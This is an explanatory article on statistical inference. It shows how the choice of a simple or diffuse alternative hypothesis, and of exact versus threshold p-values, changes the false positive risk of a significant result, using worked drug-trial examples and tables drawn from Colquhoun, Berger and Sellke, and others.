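# How the choice of alternative hypothesis sets the false positive risk when testing a point null

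## What do a point null, a simple alternative and a diffuse alternative mean?

Researchers use a significance test to judge whether data are compatible with the hypothesis that an effect is absent. For example, a researcher compares patients on a new drug with patients on a placebo, finds a difference, and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, and many treat such a result as a discovery.

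Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, defines the false positive risk (FPR) as the probability that there is no effect, given the result of a single unbiased experiment. "Unbiased" here means that the researcher allocated patients at random, made only one comparison, and met every assumption of the test. Even in this ideal case, statisticians' estimates of the FPR for p = 0.05 range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. Most of the disagreement comes from what they assume about the effect, if there is one.

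### A trial with two groups

Take a trial that gives a blood pressure drug to 50 patients and a placebo to another 50. Changes in pressure vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). On average, pressure falls by 3.92 mmHg more in the drug group. If someone repeated the trial many times the difference would come out a little differently each time, and the standard error is the size of that variation:

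standard error = √(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 mmHg

Dividing the observed effect by its standard error gives z = 3.92/2 = 1.96. If the drug does nothing, z follows a normal curve centred at zero, and 5 per cent of the area under that curve lies further than 1.96 from zero. The two-sided p-value, which counts large rises as well as large falls, is therefore 0.05. A one-sided p-value would count only the falls and come to 0.025.

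The calculation assumes that the standard deviation is known. In small samples researchers have to estimate it, so they replace the normal curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. *The False Positive Risk* (Colquhoun, 2018) reworks the sleep data that William Gosset, writing as Student, used in 1908 to introduce the t-test. One drug gave 1.58 hours more sleep than another, with a standard error of 0.85 hours, a ratio of 1.86. With ten readings per drug, the t distribution gives p = 0.079, compared with 0.063 from the normal curve. This is one reason why published risks differ slightly even when they rest on nearly the same assumptions.

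The point null hypothesis, H0, is that the true difference is exactly zero. Hardly anyone believes that a real drug has exactly no effect on blood pressure, so Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, treat the point null as an approximation to the more realistic hypothesis that the effect is negligible. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, accept the approximation when the negligible effects lie within a quarter of a standard error of zero, which is half a mmHg in this trial. That range narrows as the sample grows, so in a very large trial a researcher may have to test the interval of negligible effects instead.

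The tests that R. A. Fisher developed in the 1920s used only a null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added the alternative hypothesis, H1, because without it nobody can calculate how often a test will miss a real effect (Machete, 2026, *Statistical Significance Revisited*). Fisher was dismayed and accused them of mental confusion.

A simple alternative specifies a single effect size, for example that the drug lowers pressure by 5.6 mmHg. In standard errors, this is δ = 5.6/2 = 2.8. If the alternative is true, repeated trials would give values of z scattered around 2.8, and 80 per cent of them would exceed 1.96. This is the power of the test, the probability of getting p below the threshold if the alternative is true. For a drug that lowers pressure by only 2 mmHg (δ = 1), the power of the same trial is about 17 per cent. Power is therefore defined only for an effect of a given size,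 and Machete complains that a widely used formula for the false positive risk ignores this.

A diffuse alternative spreads its probability over a range of effect sizes. For example, a researcher might think that the drug, if it has any effect, probably changes blood pressure by a few mmHg and could conceivably change it by ten.

In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is proportional to the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Under the null, the possible results form a bell curve centred at 0, and under the simple alternative they form one centred at 2.8. The height of each curve at the observed value, 1.96, is the likelihood of that hypothesis. Neither height means much alone, but dividing the alternative's by the null's gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the drug lowers pressure by 5.6 mmHg than if it does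 nothing.

### Why the p-value cannot answer the question

Calculating a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true. The result is a probability of data given the null, so it cannot also be the probability that the null is true given the data.

In thousands of trials like this one, some drugs would be useless and others would work. The p-value is the fraction of the useless-drug trials that would give a difference of 3.92 mmHg or more in either direction, which is 5 per cent. A reader with a positive result doesn't know whether the drug is useless, and wants to know what fraction of the positive trials came from useless drugs. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, describes the difference between these two fractions as one of denominators. The second denominator includes the true positives, and counting those requires knowing something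 about the drugs that work.

Berkson (1942), in *Tests of significance considered as evidence*, argued that it is illogical to reject a hypothesis because the data would be rare under it. Researchers should instead ask whether some other hypothesis would make the same event "relatively frequent". If there is no believable alternative, the rarity of the data under the null does not matter to the decision. Berkson also argued the converse, that an event that would be common under the null is prima facie evidence for it, not merely a failure to find evidence against it.

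Suppose the drug in the blood pressure trial either does nothing or lowers pressure by exactly 12 mmHg. The observed fall of 3.92 mmHg is then about two standard errors from the result expected if the drug does nothing, and about four from the result expected if it works. The data are unlikely under the null, with p still 0.05, but they are far less likely under the alternative, so a sensible reader would conclude that the drug probably does nothing.

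Machete, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, argues that significance tests exist to control error probabilities, and that it is a mistake to fault them for not giving the probability of a hypothesis. This seems a fair account of what the tests were for. Berger and Sellke had already answered a version of this objection by saying that people run tests to find out whether hypotheses are true, and that most non-specialists who see p = 0.05 will think the null is very likely wrong. Whatever the purpose of the test, these readers still want to know how probable the null is. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) point out in *A frequentist local false discovery rate* that answering this also requires knowing how probable the null was before the data came in and how the test statistic would be distributed if the alternative were true.

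### From Bayes' theorem to the false positive risk

Bayes' theorem combines these ingredients. It is easiest to use in the form of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by one minus its probability. Even odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and odds of 9 to a probability of 0.9. The theorem is then

posterior odds of H1 = Bayes factor × prior odds of H1

"Prior" means before the data and "posterior" means after them. The Bayes factor, BF, is the probability of the data under H1 divided by their probability under H0. For a simple alternative, it is the likelihood ratio. Some authors, including Berger and Sellke, invert it, so that large values favour the null. Here the probability under H1 is always the numerator.

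If the posterior odds of H1 are O, then H1 has probability O/(1 + O), which leaves 1/(1 + O) for the null. Putting the theorem in place of O gives

FPR = 1 / (1 + BF × prior odds of H1)

Suppose the Bayes factor is 4 and the prior odds are even. The false positive risk is then 1/(1 + 4 × 1) = 0.20. If the prior probability of a real effect were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the prior odds would be 1/9 and the same Bayes factor would give a risk of 1/(1 + 4/9) = 0.69.

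The step from O to 1/(1 + O) works only if H0 and H1 together cover every possibility. Machete correctly objects that a point alternative can never be the negation of the null. For example, "the drug does nothing" and "the drug lowers pressure by 5.6 mmHg" leave out a drug that lowers it by 3 mmHg. Strictly, a false positive risk calculated from a simple alternative is the probability of the null if only those two effects are possible. Whether it is a good guide to the actual risk depends on how much it changes when one assumes a different effect size, or a range of sizes.

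The FPR has had several names. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, called it the false discovery rate, a term statisticians already used in multiple testing. A laboratory may test many hypotheses at once, such as whether storage alters the abundance of each of 1,147 bacterial species, an example that Xiang and colleagues analyse. In that setting, the false discovery rate is the expected fraction of true nulls among the hypotheses the procedure rejects. This is an average over the batch, and a result that barely passes the threshold is more doubtful than the average suggests. For a result with a particular value of the test statistic, specialists in multiple testing use the *local* false discovery rate, whose Bayesian version is the same posterior probability of the null as the FPR.

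Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that the borrowed name might have been a mistake but kept it for consistency. The 2017 paper dropped it, and by 2018 Colquhoun called it "a foolish choice". The statistician David Spiegelhalter had suggested "risk" over "rate" because the number is for interpreting one experiment and does not estimate errors over the long run. Machete lists "false finding rate" and "one minus the positive predictive value" as other names for the probability of the null given a result beyond the threshold.

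### Two different things called "the prior"

Before seeing the data, a researcher who wants an FPR has to decide how probable a real effect is and how large it is likely to be if it exists. People call both of these "the prior", which causes much of the confusion in this subject. Two pharmacologists might agree that a drug has an even chance of working but disagree about whether a working drug would lower blood pressure by 2 mmHg or by 20.

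Berger and Sellke keep the two apart in their notation. They write π0 for the prior probability of the null, so that a real effect has probability 1 − π0, and g for the distribution of effect sizes under H1. In the formula for the FPR, π0 enters through the prior odds and g enters through the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor for a diffuse alternative is a weighted average of likelihoods:

BF = (average of the likelihood over effect sizes, with weights g) / (likelihood of zero effect)

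If H1 gave equal probability to true falls of 3, 6 and 9 mmHg, we would average the heights of the three bell curves at z = 1.96 and divide by the height of the null curve at that point. For a continuous range of falls, the calculation is the same except that an integral replaces the average.

Berger and Sellke warn against treating the Bayes factor as the evidence of the data alone, because although π0 does not appear in it, g does, and g is also part of the prior. Colquhoun counts it as an advantage that a simple alternative needs only a prior probability and no prior distribution, and the arithmetic is easier. But naming one effect size puts all the probability of H1 on that size, which is about as definite an opinion on g as anyone could hold.

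A common default for π0 is 0.5. This makes the prior odds 1 and reduces the formula to FPR = 1/(1 + BF), so any difference between two answers must come from the treatment of effect sizes. The figures below use this default wherever the null has its own probability.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

A lump prior gives the exact null value some probability of its own. Berger and Sellke picture it as a smooth curve with a sharp spike near zero, whereas a smooth prior has no such spike.

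| Set-up | Probability on exactly zero | Remaining probability | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump plus a simple alternative | 0.5 | All on one effect size, such as 5.6 mmHg | Prior probability of a real effect, and δ |
| Lump plus a diffuse alternative | 0.5 | Spread over a range of sizes, such as a bell curve around zero | Prior probability of a real effect, and the shape and width of the spread |
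| Smooth prior | None | Everything, spread continuously | Shape and width of the spread |

With a lump of prior probability on the point null and a simple alternative, p = 0.05 gives an FPR of about 0.27 in Colquhoun's standard t-test example. With a lump and a diffuse alternative, Berger and Sellke find FPRs ranging from 0.33 for a sample of five observations to 0.82 for a sample of a thousand, with the spread of effect sizes held fixed.

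The smooth prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability, either before or after the data, so those who use it ask instead how probable it is that the true effect is zero or lies in the opposite direction to the one observed. If the prior is very wide, this probability equals the one-sided p-value. *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) gives an example in which the observed difference is 2 mmHg, two standard errors from zero, and the probability and the p-value are both 0.023. For the drug trial above, with z = 1.96, the probability is 0.025. The 0.025 is about the direction of the effect, while the 0.82 is about whether there is an effect, and part of the dispute is over which of these a researcher who tests a null hypothesis wants to know.

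## How large is the false positive risk against one specific effect size?

The FPR of 0.27 for p = 0.05 comes from an imaginary experiment with two groups of 16 people, one treated and one not. Individual responses vary with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Under the null the treatment does nothing, and under the alternative it raises the average response by exactly 1 SD. The test then has a power of 0.78, close to the 0.8 that researchers often aim for.

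In 2014 Colquhoun estimated the risk by simulating 100,000 experiments in which the treatment worked and another 100,000 in which it did nothing, with a t-test on each. To find the risk for a p-value just under 0.05, Colquhoun counted only the tests with p between 0.045 and 0.05, whereas many other authors also include smaller p-values. The count was 1,424 among the experiments with a real effect and 511 among those without. Under the null all p-values are equally likely, so about 500 of the 100,000 should fall in a band 0.005 wide. Someone who claimed a discovery in all 1,935 cases would be wrong 511 times, or 26 per cent of the time.

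The 2017 paper replaced the simulation with an exact calculation. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.354 SD, so the alternative lies 1/0.354 = 2.83 standard errors from zero. For groups of this size, a two-sided p of 0.05 corresponds to t = 2.04. At that point the null curve has a height of 0.0526 and the alternative curve a height of 0.290. (A figure caption in the paper misprints the first number as 0.526.) Then

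likelihood ratio = 0.290 / (2 × 0.0526) = 2.76

FPR = 1 / (1 + 2.76) = 0.27

The data are less than three times as probable when the treatment works as when it does nothing. Many readers mistakenly take p = 0.05 to mean odds of 19 to 1 that the treatment works.

### When a real effect is unlikely to begin with

These figures give the treatment an even chance of working. Most candidate drugs fail, so Colquhoun also tries a prior probability of 0.1. There are then nine useless treatments for every one that works. In the simulation, that means counting the 511 false positives nine times over, which makes 4,599 of them against 1,424 true positives, and the FPR rises to 76 per cent. The exact formula gives the same answer when the prior odds are 1/9. Colquhoun's results for smaller p-values, all with 16 people per group, are:

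| Observed p | Likelihood ratio | FPR, prior probability 0.5 | FPR, prior probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 27% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 6.1% | 37% |
| 0.005 | 29 | 3.4% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.0% | 8.2% |

To lower the FPR to 5 per cent in this experiment, a researcher would need p = 0.0079 if the treatment had an even chance of working, and p = 0.00045 if it had one chance in ten. For homeopathic pills identical to the placebo, the prior probability is zero and every significant result is a false positive, however small its p-value.

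A large likelihood ratio cannot always make up for a low prior probability. Colquhoun illustrates this with a courtroom puzzle in which the evidence is 250 times more probable if the suspect is guilty than if innocent. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 before the evidence, they are 250 to 1,000 after it, which is still 4 to 1 against.

The physiologists Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, called a prior probability of 0.1 "wholly unrealistic". They asked 11 senior colleagues how often experiments had supported their hypotheses, and the average answer was 69.6 per cent. They also looked at 25 recent papers, mostly on cardiovascular biology, and 22 of them (88 per cent) rejected the null. With a likelihood ratio of 2.76, a prior probability of 0.696 would give an FPR of 14 per cent, and one of 0.88 would give about 5 per cent.

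I would not put much weight on either survey, since both count significant results, which are not the same as real effects.

Loiselle and Ramchandra concede that their reasoning is somewhat circular. Journals also prefer positive results. Even if all 25 hypotheses had been true, tests with a power of 0.78 would have detected only 19 or 20 effects, so the 22 successes are some evidence of unpublished failures, although the sample is too small to be sure. Colquhoun rejects any prior probability above 0.5 without hard evidence, because it amounts to claiming to know the answer before doing the experiment. He therefore calls the 27 per cent a minimum.

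### Does the direction of the effect count?

The 27 per cent also depends on the factor of 2 in the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Without that factor, the ratio would be 0.290/0.0526 = 5.5 and the FPR would be about 15 per cent.

The 2 is there because a two-sided p of 0.05 can come from t = +2.04 or t = −2.04. The two are equally likely if the treatment does nothing, so the likelihood under the null counts both. If the treatment raises the average by 1 SD, −2.04 almost never happens, so the likelihood under the alternative counts only +2.04. The calculation therefore uses only the p-value and ignores the sign of t, although a researcher who has the p-value nearly always knows which group did better.

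In about half of the simulation's 511 false positives, the untreated group must have scored higher than the treated group. A researcher who predicted an increase, and saw one, can exclude those. That leaves about 255 false positives and 1,424 true ones, so the false positive risk is 255/1,679, or about 15 per cent.

Little has been published about this choice. Colquhoun's reason for it is that the test is two-sided, and for the same reason he inserts a 2 into a formula by the epidemiologist Steven Goodman, who did not include one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper's argument that p-values smaller than the observed one are irrelevant because they did not occur, since a difference in the opposite direction did not occur either. *Likelihood Ratio and False Positive Risk*, a set of notes with code based on Colquhoun's, plots the ratios for one-sided and two-sided tests side by side,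 and uses a one-sided test where the direction of the effect is already clear.

The 2 makes sense if the alternative is split equally, so that a treatment that works is as likely to lower the average by 1 SD as to raise it. For an observed t of +2.04, the likelihood under this alternative is half of 0.290 plus half of almost nothing. Dividing by 0.0526 gives 2.76 again. Colquhoun's figure is therefore right for a researcher who has no idea which way the effect will go, as might be true of a new form of brain stimulation. It is too high for a trial of a drug designed to lower blood pressure, if the pressure fell.

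The researcher has to settle this before seeing the data. If blood pressure had risen by 3.92 mmHg in the drug trial, that result would have been about 12,000 times less probable under "the drug lowers pressure by 5.6 mmHg" than under the null. A researcher who would have reported a harmful effect in that case was using the two-way alternative from the start, and should accept its higher FPR.

### The formula for large samples

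In large samples the t curves become normal curves, and the likelihood ratio has a simple formula. The height of a normal curve centred at δ is proportional to exp(−(z − δ)²/2) at the observed z, and the height of the null curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio for an alternative that names a direction:

likelihood ratio = exp(zδ − δ²/2)

For an alternative split equally between +δ and −δ, we average the ratios for the two:

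likelihood ratio = ½ exp(zδ − δ²/2) + ½ exp(−zδ − δ²/2) = exp(−δ²/2) cosh(zδ)

Here cosh(x) is shorthand for the average of exp(x) and exp(−x).

In the blood pressure trial, z was 1.96 and the standard error was 2 mmHg. For a drug that lowers pressure by 5.6 mmHg, δ = 2.8 and the exponent is 1.96 × 2.8 − 2.8²/2 = 1.57. The likelihood ratio is exp(1.57) = 4.8, and the FPR is 1/5.8, or 17 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other effects, with the same observed fall of 3.92 mmHg and p of 0.05.

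| Effect under the alternative | δ | Power | FPR, direction named | FPR, direction not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mmHg | 1 | 17% | 19% | 31% |
| 3.92 mmHg | 1.96 | 50% | 13% | 23% |
| 5.6 mmHg | 2.80 | 80% | 17% | 29% |
| 6.5 mmHg | 3.24 | 90% | 25% | 40% |
| 7.84 mmHg | 3.92 | 97.5% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 mmHg | 5 | 99.9% | 94% | 97% |

The FPR is lowest when the alternative equals the observed fall. With an alternative of 7.84 mmHg, the observed fall is exactly halfway between the two hypotheses, so the data favour neither if the direction is specified. With a larger alternative, p = 0.05 is evidence for the null, as it was earlier with an alternative of 12 mmHg.

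### Why power matters more than the size of the effect

Colquhoun's alternative of 1 SD looks arbitrary. Loiselle and Ramchandra reran the simulations and reported that the false positive risk for p close to 0.05 depended on the inputs, "especially the critical effect size". Colquhoun holds that other effect sizes give the same results as long as the sample size changes to keep power constant.

The two claims are compatible. The likelihood ratio depends on the effect only through δ, the effect divided by its standard error, and δ also determines the power. *False positive risk calculations*, Longstaff and Colquhoun's help notes for a web calculator, lists three experiments with a power of about 0.78: an effect of 1 SD with 16 people per group, 0.5 SD with 61, and 0.2 SD with 375. These give δ = 2.83, 2.76 and 2.74, so the alternative curve is in nearly the same place each time and has nearly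 the same height at the observed result. Colquhoun later plotted the FPR at this power for effects from 0.1 SD, which needs 1,495 people per group, to 2 SD, which needs five. The FPR hardly changes up to 1 SD and falls slightly beyond that, where the groups are very small. If the sample size stays fixed, however, changing the effect size changes δ, and the FPR changes as Loiselle and Ramchandra found.

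The 2014 paper describes the FPR for p near 0.05 as "almost independent of power". With an effect of 1 SD and a prior probability of 0.5, Colquhoun finds an FPR of 25 per cent with four people per group (power 0.22), 21 per cent with eight (power 0.46) and 27 per cent with 16 (power 0.78). It seems odd that the FPR is about as low with four people per group as with 16.

At p = 0.05, the likelihood ratio for a named direction is the same whether power is 80 per cent or 20 per cent. The centre of the alternative curve is 0.84 standard errors above 1.96 in the first case and 0.84 below it in the second, and a normal curve has the same height at equal distances on either side of its centre. The ratio peaks at a power of 50 per cent, where the curve is centred on 1.96. Lakens (2015) reports that, at this power, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 occur about 3.8 per cent of the time if the effect is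 real and 1 per cent of the time if it is not.

This symmetry holds only for p-values near 0.05, the threshold that defines the power. For p = 0.001, Colquhoun puts the false positive risk at 11 per cent with four people per group, 2.9 per cent with eight and 1.0 per cent with 16. In the smallest experiment, p = 0.001 requires a difference of about 4 SD if the sample SD matches the true SD. A difference that large would be surprising whether the true effect were 1 SD or zero, so it distinguishes between them less well than the same p-value would in a larger experiment.

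### Alternatives that are too far from the data

As the power approaches 100 per cent, so does the FPR for p = 0.05. Colquhoun shows this by raising the number of people per group from 16 to 64 while keeping the alternative at 1 SD. The power rises to 0.9999 and the likelihood ratio drops from 2.76 to 0.0045, so the data are 222 times more probable if the treatment does nothing than if it has a 1 SD effect. The FPR rises from 0.27 to 0.996. (The preprint gives the starting FPR as 0.78, but that is the power with 16 per group.)

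This is because the same p-value corresponds to a smaller difference in a larger sample. The third column below gives the difference that produces p = 0.05 when the sample's spread matches the true spread.

| People per group | Power for an effect of 1 SD | Difference that gives p = 0.05 | Likelihood ratio | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.73 SD | 3.05 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 1.07 SD | 3.85 | 21% |
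| 16 | 0.78 | 0.72 SD | 2.76 | 27% |
| 64 | 0.9999 | 0.35 SD | 0.0045 | 99.6% |

The FPR is lowest with eight people per group because the observed difference is then closest to 1 SD. With 64 per group, the observed difference is about two standard errors from zero and almost four from the alternative. If the treatment had an effect of 1 SD, 98.7 per cent of such experiments would give p below 0.001, so a p-value as large as 0.05 would be very unlikely. This is an example of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a result that is significant by the usual test supports the null.

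Few people are certain that the effect is either 0 or 1 SD. An observed difference of 0.35 SD fits a true effect of 0.35 SD far better than it fits either hypothesis, and it favors the null only because the single alternative, 1 SD, fits even worse.

### Does a realistic power solve the problem?

Colquhoun replies that nobody should run the calculation with a power of 0.9999, which experiments hardly ever achieve: "If you use a silly power, you'll get a silly answer." According to the calculator's help notes, users should choose a sample size that makes the calculated power match their experiment's.

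This rules out the worst cases, but realistic powers cover a wide range. Hooper (2009), in *The Bayesian interpretation of a P-value depends only weakly on statistical power*, puts the power of typical published studies between 40 and 95 per cent. The 2014 paper quotes an estimate of median power in neuroscience of between about 8 and 31 per cent. With z = 1.96 and no specified direction, the normal formula gives an FPR of 42 per cent at a power of 8 per cent, 23 per cent at 50, 40 per cent at 90 and 53 per cent at 95. Many clinical trials reasonably aim for a power of 90 per cent. The FPR is nearly constant only between powers of about 20 and 80 per cent.

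Power has to be calculated for a particular effect size, and one option is to use the effect that the experiment found. Colquhoun does this for a study of brain stimulation and memory, with eight people and p = 0.043. The observed effect of 1.10 SD implies a power of 0.54 and an FPR of 18 per cent. The 2017 paper had assumed adequate power and reached 23 per cent for the same p-value. But as Hooper points out, power calculated from the observed effect is always 50 per cent when p = 0.05, at least in large samples. The FPR is then 23 per cent whatever the treatment, so the calculation only converts the p-value to another scale.

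*Likelihood Ratio and False Positive Risk* recommends using the smallest difference of interest, fixed before the experiment. This is more defensible because the alternative then depends on the subject rather than the data, but the power can still change. In the notes' example, researchers want to detect a difference of 1.4 units. They think the SD is around 1 but allow for 1.5 to be safe, and recruit 19 people per group for a power of 80 per cent. The SD turns out to be 1.2. At p = 0.05, the FPR without a named direction is about 28 per cent with an SD of 1.5 but about 47 per cent with an SD of 1.2, so the smaller SD leaves the null almost as probable as the alternative.

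A user could instead keep the power at 0.8 and set the alternative to whatever effect size gives that power. In the blood pressure trial, the alternative would be 5.6 mmHg with 50 patients per group and 0.56 mmHg with 5,000. But recruiting more patients does not change the drug's likely effect. Fixing the power makes sense when researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect they thought plausible, because that effect is then 2.8 standard errors. It makes much less sense for a large database assembled for another purpose.

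Hooper objects that a single effect size, as a prior distribution, is "a very strange one". Someone who thinks a risk factor might double the odds of a disease must surely also allow that it might multiply them by 1.5 or 2.5. Colquhoun defends this choice by arguing that a single experiment has one fixed true effect, so it makes no sense to draw a different effect at random for each simulated test. But the size of that effect is unknown, so it can be given a probability distribution, just as Colquhoun gives a probability to whether the treatment works, which is also fixed.

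The FPR also depends less on power when the alternative is spread over a range of effect sizes. Hooper uses a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the smallest clinically significant effect. For p = 0.05 and even prior odds, the FPR is 32 per cent at 40 per cent power and 39 per cent at 95 per cent power. Against a single effect of that size, with its direction unspecified, the corresponding figures are 23 and 53 per cent.

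## Should the calculation use the exact p-value or every result below the threshold?

Colquhoun's 27 per cent is the false positive risk among experiments whose p-value is almost exactly 0.05. Many other authors count every experiment with p of 0.05 or less and get a much lower figure from the same set-up. Colquhoun calls the first method "p-equals" and the second "p-less-than".

In the simulation with 16 people per group, p was below 0.05 in about 78,000 of the 100,000 experiments on a treatment that worked and in about 5,000 of the 100,000 on one that did nothing. Someone who claimed a discovery in all 83,000 cases would be wrong 6 per cent of the time. The error rate rises to 26 per cent if only p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 are counted.

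If only one treatment in ten works, nine are ineffective for each effective one, so the number of false positives is multiplied by nine. The p-less-than calculation then gives 45,000 false positives and 78,000 true positives, an FPR of 37 per cent. (Colquhoun gives 36 per cent, which corresponds to a power of 0.8.) The p-equals calculation gives 76 per cent.

The likelihood ratio for p-less-than is simply

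likelihood ratio = power / threshold = 0.78 / 0.05 = 15.6

compared with 2.76 for p-equals.

The 6 per cent is an average over results with very different p-values. In this experiment the power at a threshold of 0.001 is 0.24, so about 24,000 of the true positives have p below 0.001, compared with only 100 of the false positives. These strong results lower the average, but they are little help in judging an experiment that gave p = 0.049. An experiment with p = 0.01 has an FPR of 6.1 per cent, close to the average. The average is therefore too low for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and too high for smaller ones.

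*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) proves in general that, if the null is true, the average Bayes factor of the significant results is exactly power divided by threshold. Each result's Bayes factor is the height of the alternative curve divided by the height of the null curve. Averaging under the null weights each result by the height of the null curve, which cancels the denominator. Adding up what remains over the significant results gives the area under the alternative curve there, which is the power. Dividing this by the area under the null curve over the same results, which is the threshold, gives the average.

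### How the alternative enters each calculation

If the calculation counts every result below the threshold (the p-less-than approach), the choice of alternative affects the false positive risk (FPR) only through power. Since power cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio at the 0.05 threshold cannot exceed 20, and with even prior odds the FPR cannot fall below 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. More power always lowers the FPR under this approach, but if the calculation uses the exact p-value (p-equals), increasing power beyond a certain point raises it.

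The table uses the large-sample formula, with even prior odds and no direction named.

| Power | Likelihood ratio, p ≤ 0.05 | FPR, p ≤ 0.05 | Likelihood ratio, p = 0.05 | FPR, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.4 | 23% | 2.2 | 31% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% | 3.4 | 23% |
| 80% | 16 | 6% | 2.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 18 | 5% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 97.5% | 19.5 | 5% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 5% | 0.03 | 97% |

At a power of 99.9 per cent, nearly every experiment on a real effect gives a significant result, so the significant results as a group are very reliable. But a result whose p-value is only just below 0.05 is probably a false positive.

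A larger sample can therefore make a result more convincing by one method and less convincing by the other. Going from eight to 16 people per group in Colquhoun's experiment lowers the p-less-than FPR from 10 to 6 per cent, but raises the p-equals FPR from 21 to 27 per cent. Senn (2016), in *P Values*, explains that if a Bayesian knows only that the result was significant, a real effect becomes more probable as power increases, but if the Bayesian knows the exact p-value, it eventually becomes less probable.

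### What a reader loses by hearing only "significant"

Berger and Sellke ask what someone should believe after hearing only that a result was at least as extreme as some value. If that value corresponds to p, the null gives such a result a probability of p, and no alternative can give it a probability above 1. The Bayes factor is therefore at most 1/p, and with even prior odds the lowest possible FPR is

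FPR = 1 / (1 + 1/p)

For p = 0.05, the minimum false positive risk is 0.048, almost the same as the p-value. The risk is close to this minimum for someone who is very uncertain about the size of a real effect, because most of the sizes they consider possible would almost certainly give a significant result. So the common belief that p = 0.05 leaves a 5 per cent chance of a false positive is nearly right for a reader with this prior who knows only that p was 0.05 or less.

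Knowing the exact p-value can greatly change the FPR. In Berger and Sellke's example with a thousand observations, the possible effects follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals that of a single observation, or about 32 standard errors. A real effect would therefore give a significant result 95 per cent of the time. If we know only that the result was significant, the FPR is 5 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent if we learn that z was 1.96, because a real effect would usually have produced a far larger z.

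Berger and Sellke illustrate the distinction with a scale that sometimes sticks and flashes a light when it does. Suppose that a heavier object is stronger evidence against the null. If the scale sticks at 100, the object could weigh anything above 100, so the stuck reading is stronger evidence than a normal reading, which means that the object weighs 100. A researcher who has z = 1.96 but reasons from "z was at least 1.96" treats a normal reading as a stuck one and so overstates the evidence against the null.

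Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, described the same conflict geometrically. The significance test uses the area under the tail of a curve, while the Bayesian argument uses the curve's height at the observed point. Lindley accepted that Neyman and Pearson's theory gives a reason for using the area, since the tail is the best region in which to reject the null at a chosen error rate. But a researcher who has calculated p from the data knows that the result fell "exactly on the edge" of this region, not just somewhere within it. Lindley concluded that the researcher should compare the likelihoods at that point.

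### The same distinction in lists of discoveries

Specialists in multiple testing have names for what the two approaches calculate: p-equals gives the local false discovery rate, and p-less-than gives what *fdrSAFE* (2024) calls the "tail-end" rate. Both terms come from work that Bradley Efron and colleagues published in 2001 and 2002, but Colquhoun (2019, in *A response to critiques*) finds it astonishing that the approaches have no generally accepted names. For each hypothesis, software often reports a q-value, which is roughly an estimate of the tail-end rate. Xiang and colleagues warn that readers who take the q-value as the probability that a particular discovery is false will be systematically overconfident.

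One simulation has 3,000 tests, of which 150 involve a real effect two standard errors above zero. On average, about 24 of the real effects and four of the nulls give z above 3, so 14 per cent of these results are false positives. Among results with z very close to 3, 26 per cent are false positives.

The gap can be wider for the last result on a list of discoveries ranked by p-value. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran simulations of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to hold the false discovery rate below a chosen level. With that level set at 5 per cent, the discovery with the largest p-value was false more than 30 per cent of the time in some settings. A laboratory that followed up the whole list would waste little money overall, but might still do better to drop the last discovery.

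### Why two papers disagree about p = 0.005

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They argued that this would cut the minimum false positive rate from 33 to 5 per cent if the prior odds of a real effect were 1 to 10. Colquhoun calculates that p = 0.005 leaves a false positive risk of 24 per cent when the prior probability of a real effect is 0.1. He attributes the difference to Benjamin and colleagues' use of p-less-than, which counts every result below the threshold instead of using the exact p-value.

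Most of the gap between 5 and 24 per cent comes from considering a result of exactly 0.005 instead of every result below it, but power also plays a part. The 5 per cent is a minimum because it assumes a power of 100 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.005 = 200, posterior odds of 200 × 1/10 = 20, and an FPR of 1/21. In Colquhoun's experiment, the power is 78 per cent at the 0.05 threshold but only about 44 per cent at 0.005. With that lower power and Colquhoun's prior probability, the p-less-than FPR is about 9 per cent. Using the exact p-value raises it to 24 per cent.

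Benjamin and colleagues also use p-equals in the same paper. They calculate a Bayes factor of between 14 and 26 for p = 0.005. With their own prior odds of 1 to 10, this gives an FPR of between 28 and 42 per cent for a result exactly at the new threshold. They don't report this FPR, although they make the equivalent calculation for p = 0.05 and find odds of at least 3 to 1 in favour of the null. Berger and Sellke, who already knew the difference between the two methods, are both among the paper's 72 authors.

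Their formula suits their immediate purpose, which was to find what fraction of a field's significant findings would be false under a new rule. That calculation has to include findings with very small p-values. A researcher with p = 0.0049 would be wrong, though, to quote the 5 per cent as the risk for that result.

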